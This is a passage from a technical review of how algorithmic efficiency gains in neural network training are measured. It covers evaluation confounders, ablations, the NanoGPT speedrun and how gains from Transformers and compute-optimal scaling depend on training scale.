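The problem persists in recent work on optimizers. Many papers report that a new optimizer trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care and found that none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing just the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast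 for a 100-million-parameter model. Multiplying gains from the literature, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the innovations they didn't test, therefore probably overstates the total.

In some fields the published results are too inconsistent to show which way the bias goes. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, or removing parameters from a network to make it smaller. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, and the most common combination of dataset and architecture appeared in only 22 papers. Newer methods didn't consistently beat older ones, and Blalock and colleagues could not determine how much the field had progressed in three decades. The perplexity study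 avoids the most serious of these inconsistencies because its models are tested on the same three texts.

### Inconsistent tests

Researchers can use the same test text but run the test differently. Tokenization and context length vary, and so does the handling of formatting. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which undoing some artificial formatting in WikiText-103 improved perplexity by about 10%. Letting a model adapt to the text during the test can help about as much. If researchers gradually adopted more favourable procedures, Ho and colleagues' study overstates progress.

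At least one change instead makes newer models look worse. Evaluators measure perplexity by moving a window of text along the document. With large models, they move it in bigger steps to save computation, so many tokens have less preceding text to help predict them. This can raise perplexity by about 10%.

Ho and colleagues argue that a yearly fall of about 10% in perplexity is too large to come from changes in evaluation procedure. This is convincing for the overall trend, since the changes would have to recur every year, but a year of apparent progress could still come from everyone switching procedure once. Evaluating all the models with one procedure would remove the problem, but the papers often gave too little detail even to check which procedure was used.

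### Training for the test

Benchmark scores have a related weakness, because developers can train models on material that resembles the questions. This need not be cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choose the mix of sources that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

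accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

where C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point at which scores begin to rise above random guessing, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

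The researchers then trained every model further on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. When the researchers gave the practice material to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage over the other older models similar to the one the newer models had originally shown.

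Newer models' advantage depended more on the question format than on memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had an advantage only after the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice style. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when models no longer had to pick a letter and were scored on which full answer they gave the highest probability.

This confounder inflates estimates of software progress. After the correction, the improvement in the best scores available at each level of compute shrank sixfold. That figure compares areas on a graph of accuracy against compute, so a yearly efficiency factor can't simply be divided by six. The correction may also remove some real progress, because practice in mathematics can make a model better at mathematics, and a developer who found good practice material earlier did improve the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues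 also found that Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute. Its developers had trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is optimal for its size, so something must have made up for that inefficiency.

Giving all models the same practice is a good remedy, but outside researchers can't do it to a model whose weights are secret. Ho's survey for Epoch AI treats tuning to benchmarks as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

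### Distillation and the missing teacher

Compute estimates for a distilled model usually count only the small model, the student. Suppose the student takes 10²² FLOP to train, its teacher took 10²⁴, and ordinary training would need 10²³ to match the student. The apparent gain is 10-fold. If the teacher's compute is counted in full, distillation took about ten times as much compute as ordinary training. If 100 students share the teacher, each student's share of the teacher's compute is 10²² FLOP and the gain is 5-fold. With about 11 students, distillation takes as much compute per student as ordinary training.

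*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested when distillation saves compute, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only while the student's compute stayed below a limit that rose with its size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. Ordinary training was also better when a new teacher had to be trained for only one student.

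Leaving out the teacher's compute therefore makes software progress look too fast, especially in comparisons that pick the model with the least compute at each score. Adopting distillation is a one-time step, so it inflates a yearly rate only while the practice spreads or while teachers grow relative to their students. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A follower who can use an existing model's outputs needs less compute to catch up. But, as Ho's survey points out, distillation doesn't give the developer of the largest model a way to surpass that model with the same budget.

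Researchers can add a share of the teacher's compute to the student's or exclude distilled models, as the perplexity study did. Both require knowing which models are distilled, which developers don't always disclose. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Training text written by a larger model raises the same problem.

### Possible remedies

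Correcting for baselines, tests and distillation mostly requires better records or more training. Selection bias is harder to correct because the quality that drives it is unobserved. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses developer effects, which remove any advantage that a company has throughout the period but left a 41-fold spread among models. The bias remains if a company gives more compute to whichever of its projects looks most promising.

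Comparing different sizes within one model family, as the Rosetta Stone study did, is stricter, but that study had only twelve suitable models.

Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes how much compute or data developers use but has no other connection to the quality of their methods. If z is such a variable with its trend over time removed, then in his model

β = −Cov(z, ln L) / Cov(z, ln D)

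and the unobserved ε drops out. He doesn't name one, and a good one is hard to think of. A shortage of chips, for example, would limit some developers' compute for reasons unrelated to their skill. It would also give them a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, and then z is correlated with ε after all.

Researchers without an instrument can at least use the bias formula to report how their estimate changes with c. The range of estimates would be wide for the perplexity study, but it would include uncertainty that bootstrapping leaves out.

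Whitfill also suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random. This makes the covariance c zero by design. It also removes the collinearity, because a researcher can give an LSTM and a modern Transformer the same budgets. Random assignment doesn't prevent poor tuning of the older method, so the researcher has to control that separately. The researcher also has to pay for every training run, including large runs of methods that everyone already expects to do badly.

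## Retraining old and new methods at a small fixed scale

Researchers can avoid most of these confounders by training all the models themselves. They train one model with an old method and another with a new method on the same data, evaluate both on the same text, and record how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Differences between developers can't explain the resulting efficiency gain, because the same people trained both models. The gain is the causal effect of replacing one method with the other for that model size, text and loss.

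Both methods have to reach the target loss, so the target can be no lower than what the weaker method can reach. Experiments therefore usually test modern methods at a level of performance far below what they were designed for.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used an early version of this design in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the source of the 16-month halving time for image recognition. They trained open-source copies of well-known image classifiers on ImageNet. For each one, they counted the operations it needed to match their copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed fell 44-fold. The fall has two parts, fewer passes through the images and fewer operations per pass:

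| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet (1/0.38), but it needed only an eleventh of the passes.

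Hernandez and Brown trained all their networks on the same images, to the same target accuracy, with the same optimizer and mostly the same optimizer settings. The networks differed in many ways at once, so the 44-fold gain reflects whole designs rather than any single change. They attribute the gain to five causes, including better normalization and automated architecture search, but they ran few ablations and relied mostly on indirect evidence. The EfficientNet figure also relies on information from that network's developers.

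The networks also differed in how they changed the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. AlexNet kept its original schedule, with a tenfold cut every 30 passes, while the newer networks got a smoother one. Before they were switched to the smoother schedule, many of the newer networks had reached the target at exactly pass 31, just after the first cut. The switch often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, even though their final accuracy hardly changed.

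AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, which lowers the yearly factor over seven years only from 1.7 to 1.6. The comparison also understates the gain in one way, because the later networks were designed for higher accuracy than AlexNet's. When Hernandez and Brown shrank one of them, ResNet-50, to a more suitable size, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute.

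### Reverting one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to measure how much individual changes contributed to language models. For each ablation, they took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part with an older form, and retrained the model on C4, a corpus of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. They calculated the gain from each change by dividing the compute the reverted model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by the compute the modern model needed. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss every reverted model could reach. Reaching it takes roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and it corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which is very poor by modern standards.

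| Part of the recipe | Older form | Newer form | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal signals (normalization) | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| How the network represents the order of tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each block (activation) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
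| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

All of these gains are below 2, and they depend on the setting. Earlier experiments by other researchers found gains from 1.1 to 1.7 for rotary encoding. Gundlach and colleagues expect the figure to vary with the length of text the model processes at once, which was only 128 tokens here.

### Why the single gains don't multiply

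In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the compute each change saved depended on what else was in the recipe, so multiplying the individual gains overstated the combined gain. For the changes other than the optimizer, the product is 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

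Suppose a modern recipe needs 10 units of compute, 20 if either of two changes is reverted, and 25 if both are. Ablating each change separately gives two gains of 2, which multiply to 4, but the changes together are worth only 2.5. If the changes are instead added to the old recipe one at a time, the first lowers the compute from 25 to 20, a gain of 1.25, and the second lowers it from 20 to 10, a gain of 2. These gains multiply to 2.5 because the second step starts where the first one ended.

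The ablations overstate the total in this example because the two parts work best together, so removing either one also loses some of the benefit of the other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. In extreme cases, the ablated model may not work at all. Hernandez and Brown couldn't get a ShuffleNet to learn without batch normalization, so a naive ablation would have credited batch normalization with an infinite gain.

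Multiplying the effects measured in separate ablations can also underestimate the parts' combined effect. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect because the other compensates.

A Shapley decomposition would fairly average each change's gain over all the orders in which the changes could be made, but for four changes it requires training all 16 combinations. Gundlach and colleagues instead shrank every gain by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale until the product matched the measured total. This lowers the gain for the position of normalization from 1.87 to about 1.15. However, the experiment doesn't show that the interaction affects every change equally.

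The size of the interaction is also less certain than the contrast between 21.7 and 7.9 suggests. Almost all of that gap comes from the four changes in the Retro Transformer, since both totals imply a gain of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to that model (21.7/3.55 and 7.9/1.33). The 3.55 is the product of single gains measured in individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from lines fitted across many model sizes. A footnote in the paper also gives combined gains from individual runs, which are 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole path. On that basis, multiplying overstates the gain from the four changes by a factor of 1.3 (3.55/2.7) instead of 2.7 (3.55/1.33). Single gains still can't be multiplied safely, but the error may be fairly small.

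### Giving each method its best settings

Every method has its own best learning rate, so a comparison at one shared rate favours whichever method that rate suits. If a badly chosen rate doubles the compute the old method needs, a new method's true gain of 1.3x appears to be 2.6x.

The comparison between SGD and Adam shows how large this effect can be. SGD, the older optimizer, applies one learning rate to all parameters, while Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the step size for each parameter. A 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues found only a very small difference between SGD and Adam on Transformers with the right settings, although researchers had long considered SGD inherently worse for these models. Gundlach and colleagues got their gain of 1.67 with settings recommended by that study, including a small batch size (the amount of text processed per update). With batch sizes above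 128, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, so testing only large batches would make Adam's advantage look enormous.

Using published settings can also give misleading results. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues, who had recommended dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Models overfit little on a large web corpus. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. Keeping dropout would have made the old design look much worse than it is.

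For each ablation, Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates, and more if the best one differed from the default. They kept most other settings at values chosen for the modern Transformer, which probably favours that model. They acknowledge that undiscovered better settings could shrink the measured gains considerably, especially for the LSTM, since few researchers have studied how to scale it.

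Wen and colleagues tuned settings much more thoroughly when they compared AdamW with ten newer optimizers. They varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. The best settings differed a lot between optimizers. The best weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, although the two optimizers are similar in design. For one 520-million-parameter model, doubling the learning rate from its best value erased the advantage of one new optimizer over another. The ranking could also change during a run as the learning rate fell, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

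The problem is older than the current wave of optimizers. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches, reported that it beat Adam at training the language model BERT. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and reached a loss of 1.277 at a batch size of 32,768, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

Even careful studies can disagree about which optimizer is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon, an optimizer from 2024, clearly beat another called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in the same period. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, so both results can be right for their own settings. Batches were at most 100,000 tokens in the Semenov study's most thoroughly tuned runs and at least 400,000 in the Wen study.

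### The NanoGPT speedrun

Competition is another way to get well-tuned methods. Keller Jordan runs the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules, which fix the training and test data, the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the target, a loss of 3.28 on a web corpus called FineWeb. Entrants may change almost anything else, but they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). The baseline is a 2024 reproduction by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Training it took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By February 2025, the record was 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens.

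Each record builds on the one before, so the speed-ups multiply to the true total, unlike the gains from ablations. But the speed-ups are harder to attribute to particular changes. For example, the first record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes with both a better learning rate and rotary encoding. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists it under "Embeddings", although the record doesn't show how much of the gain came from tuning the learning rate.

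Muon's contribution is easier to check. It lowered the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and improvements to it lowered the time further to 22.3 minutes, for a total speed-up of 1.4 times. Wen and colleagues also found a speed-up of at most 1.4 times over a well-tuned AdamW for models of about the same size.

In 2026, Gundlach analysed the records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and estimated that algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. He used AI models to estimate how many operations each record took. Nearly all of the roughly 30-fold speed-up came from using fewer operations. Everything else, such as better use of the chips or lower-precision arithmetic, contributed only about 1.1-fold since 2024.

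The factor of 1.1 is probably a net figure. Upgrading the PyTorch software cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and a lower-precision number format cut it from 8.2 to 7.8, together a 1.15-fold speedup. Other changes may have reduced the number of operations while using the chips less efficiently, or the estimates of operations may be slightly off.

Engineering may also have mattered more before 2024, because the baseline's software was already highly optimised. The largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for engineering. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, so engineering's true contribution could be anything from negligible to quite large.

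The yearly rate of 1.6 depends on the choice of dates. Contestants made the whole 30-fold gain in about two years, but Gundlach spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, treating the baseline as a stand-in for the methods of GPT-2's time. This is reasonable for the early records, many of which used ideas published years before, but less so for inventions made during the contest, such as Muon.

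His analysis also came before the largest drop in the record. The table applies both choices of dates to later records. It uses training time, which he found closely tracks the number of operations.

| Record | Speed-up over the baseline | Yearly factor, counted from 2019 | Yearly factor, counted from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.2 seconds (May 2026) | 33 | 1.65 | 5.8 |
| 39.9 seconds (until 28 October 2026) | 68 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
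| 6.7 seconds (28 October 2026) | 403 | 2.4 | 12 |

The speedrun contest therefore doesn't give strong independent support for a rate of 1.6. Gundlach calls that rate suspiciously close to the 1.58 he gets from the earlier experiments at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two figures cover different periods, and only the one from the earlier experiments includes the move from LSTMs to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, when the periods overlap, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold.

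### Over-fitting to the contest

It is unclear how much of this progress would help anyone outside the contest. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This sixfold gain was larger than that of all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. A model that trains for only seconds has little time to learn common phrases, so such hints may well help it much more than they would help a large model. The 2024 perplexity study left out models with look-ups for a similar reason.

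Over-fitting to the test text is a smaller worry, though all entrants measure loss on the same 10.5 million tokens and some now automate the search. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents make about 10,000 runs, and found the agents very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but poor at coming up with new ones. Luck can't explain much of the total speedup. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account of the 81.2-second record, reports that the loss varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Cutting 2% of the training steps raised the loss by 0.0038, so a lucky difference of 0.0014 saves less than 1% of the training time. This luck also can't build up from record to record, because every new entry has to reach a loss of 3.28 again.

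Methods that work only at this size are a greater concern. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't scale, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's output scores can be. As evidence that others do, he scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's score on the HellaSwag benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the record at 124 million parameters was then 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Most of the gain therefore carried over, but Jordan ran this test before most of the records were set. Outside the contest, the Chinese lab Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2.

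The contest can also understate a method's value. According to djdumpling, several newer optimizers failed because they keep slow-moving averages that need more than the roughly 1,500 steps of a record run to help. A replacement for an existing part also has to beat a version that others have tuned by hand for months. The new method is therefore usually the badly tuned one in a mature speedrun, the reverse of most optimizer papers. djdumpling's successful change instead added a small correction to the network's attention layers and left everything else in place.

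Fixing the data stream also excludes some real improvements. In January 2025, a contestant used a more efficient tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and finished in 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99. Jordan listed the run as notable but didn't count it because it changed the tokens.

### What counting operations misses

Some improvements barely change the number of operations but make training more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues give RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules as examples, which had small gains in the ablations but make runs noticeably more stable. If one run in three fails at the end and has to be repeated, a developer uses on average 1.5 times the compute of a single run. A comparison of successful runs leaves out this extra compute.

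Other improvements make very large models practical. FlashAttention reduces the movement of data in a chip's memory, and parallel training splits a model across many chips. Neither reduces the number of operations, and a model with 3.6 million parameters hardly needs either. The 1.1-fold gain from the speedrun is therefore a poor guide to the value of engineering at the frontier.

Comparing final runs also leaves out the compute used to find a method. In its summary of Hernandez and Brown's study, OpenAI points out that architecture search, which helped produce EfficientNet, widens the gap between the compute for the final run and the compute for the whole project. OpenAI also notes that the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it excludes any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods.

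Finally, outsiders can't retrain a method that its developers keep secret. Speedrun contestants have to publish their methods, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of mid-2025, describes many improvements that had not yet appeared anywhere outside the contest's code. AI companies have no such obligation, so experiments with public recipes measure only public progress, and the leading companies may have improved faster.

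## How efficiency gains change with the scale of training

The ablations in the previous section measured each gain at one small scale. The same gains apply to frontier models only if a method that halves the compute needed for a 10¹⁵ FLOP run also halves the compute needed for a run ten billion times as large. This seems roughly true for some methods, but it is badly wrong for the Transformer.

### Why one multiplier can fail

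Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, falls as a power of compute. It is a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one, where p and q are the scaling exponents. The old method with compute C and the new one with compute C′ perform equally well when

a·C^(−p) = b·C′^(−q)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/q) · C^(p/q), so the compute-equivalent gain is

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

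The efficiency gain is a single number only if p = q. The two methods then give parallel lines on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the horizontal distance between them is constant. If q is larger than p, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks, and a method that looked good in small experiments can end up wasting compute. According to Ho's survey for Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but bad at large scale.

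In this formula, C is the old method's compute. The same gain in terms of the new method's compute is (a/b)^(1/p) · C′^(q/p − 1), which has a different exponent, so it matters which of the two a paper means. As an example, let q be a third larger than p and let the gain be 8 when the new method uses 10¹⁵ FLOP. The gain then grows with the cube root of the new method's compute:

| Compute used by the new method | Gain | Compute the old method would need |
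|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8 | 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 80 | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 800 | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |

All three rows compare the same two methods. The gain rises a hundredfold without anyone inventing anything.

### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

These numbers are close to what Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared LSTMs with Transformers. They trained eight sizes each of an LSTM, a modern Transformer and the "Retro" Transformer from the previous section. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters to about 11 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers.

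The researchers trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes of each design and used the trend to set it for the other sizes. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

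The modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 (about 10¹⁵ FLOP) to 29 times at a loss of 4.4. The paper's first version (November 2025) gives the Transformer's scaling exponent as 0.094. The growth of the gain in the current version (November 2026) suggests that the LSTM's exponent is about three quarters as large, or roughly 0.07. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,600 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 20,000 times as much for an LSTM.

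The other changes had little effect on the slope. The lines for the modern and Retro Transformers are almost parallel, and so are those for Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD, although the SGD runs were less stable. Gundlach and colleagues did not test each small change separately across scales, so two of them could have effects that cancel out.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

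Another large improvement, a better split of compute between parameters and training tokens, also depends on scale but doesn't follow a simple power law. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Later studies attributed the error to Kaplan's small models, a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training, and a parameter count that left out the tables that translate between tokens and numbers.

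Gundlach and colleagues trained no models for this comparison. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and calculated the loss that each rule would lead to. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a network of 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.22. The best split under the formula is 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12. With the best split, a developer could reach 2.22 using 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7. Their formula gives these gains at other scales:

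| Training compute | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so an experiment there would have found almost nothing to gain.

The larger figures probably overstate how much compute developers saved in practice, because developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For GPT-3's budget, the rule gives about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which would use 11 times as much compute as necessary. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3 times as much compute as necessary, similar to the 3.4 for Gopher. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

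### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM at the 2023 compute frontier. Each change's share of the total is its share of the logarithm:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Retro Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
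| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The 2.6 combines the 1.33 measured between the Retro and modern Transformers with a rough figure of 2 for mixtures of experts, taken from the literature.

The division of the gain between the top two rows is less certain than the combined gain. The Retro Transformers in the experiments already had plenty of text for their size, so the fitted lines give a combined gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues divided this by 3.7 to estimate how a Transformer with Kaplan's split would have done. An error in the 3.7 would therefore change the gain in each row but not the combined gain.

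On a logarithmic scale, 3,360 is 81% of the 22,000-fold gain that the experiments set out to explain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unaccounted for. Gundlach and colleagues also take factors of 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers from the literature, which would raise the total to about 16,000. Coming this close to 22,000 is encouraging but proves little, because that figure is itself an extrapolation and could be off by a factor of 100 or more in either direction.

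A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same inventions give only about a 16-fold gain (7.9 from the modern Transformer times 2 from mixtures of experts), or 1.3-fold a year. A developer that never increased its budget would have seen something like the lower rate, while one that kept up with the frontier would have seen the higher one. Small experiments are also a poor way to find the most valuable ideas, because the Transformer's advantage looks modest at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

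The compute frontier in these calculations is a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the largest runs were well above it. GPT-3 had already used about 25 times as much compute in 2020. If the fitted lines still hold at that scale, the companies with the largest budgets had efficiency gains over an LSTM considerably larger than 3,360-fold.

### How far the lines stretch

It is very uncertain whether they hold that far. Ho's survey describes the first version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of 10²³. The extrapolation for the LSTM is much longer. To match the Retro Transformer with the better split at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Ho, all the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its line extends more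 than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. The fit also ignores results below 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the line is based on data spanning less than one order of magnitude of compute.

Even the gain at a loss of 4.4 seems to depend on this line. In the first version, the gain was 26-fold, and the Transformer used about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An LSTM would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match it, several times the compute of any LSTM run that Ho describes.

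Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total changes if the LSTM's exponent is 10% higher or lower. If the LSTM's line still passes through the same point at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. If they instead hold the constant *a* fixed, which moves the line away from the data, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more reasonable, but its ends still differ by a factor of 74. An error of 10% is quite possible, since Porian and colleagues got exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 for Transformers alone, and the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and a different tokenizer, imply 0.154.

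The revision of the paper shows the same sensitivity:

| Result | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's split, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 725 | 352 |
| Total, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Yearly factor | 2.2 | 2.1 |
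| Share from scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

Between the versions, the gains at small scale rose, while the extrapolated gains fell by about 15% at 2017 compute and by about half at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The yearly factor barely changed because it is the eleventh root of the total gain, and halving the total lowers that root by only about 6%. Ho's February 2026 discussion uses the older figures, including a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

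Several features of the experiment could bias the LSTM's slope. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favours the LSTM, since Transformers tend to do better with long contexts. But better settings for the LSTMs might make their slope steeper. The LSTMs also had a single layer at every size, which worked best at the sizes tested. At 20 tokens per parameter, though, the extrapolation describes a one-layer LSTM with nearly 400 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well that would work.

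The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The gain would be constant across scales only if the LSTM's exponent were about a third higher than the fits suggest. Earlier research on speech recognition also found that LSTMs could be more efficient than Transformers at small scale and less efficient at large scale. Ho points to a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found similar changes in reinforcement learning, where some improvements made the training curves steeper.

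Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress, though. A method whose advantage grows with scale brings no additional gain while training compute stays constant, and Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before his survey without much growth in compute. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### Methods that catch up as models grow

Several other inventions may also depend on scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided well-known methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested some of each by training small GPT-2-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline needed, divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss:

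| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. Sparse attention skips many of these comparisons, and multi-query attention shares some of the calculations to make the trained model faster. Training with either method was less efficient than with standard attention at the smaller size, but almost as efficient at the larger one.

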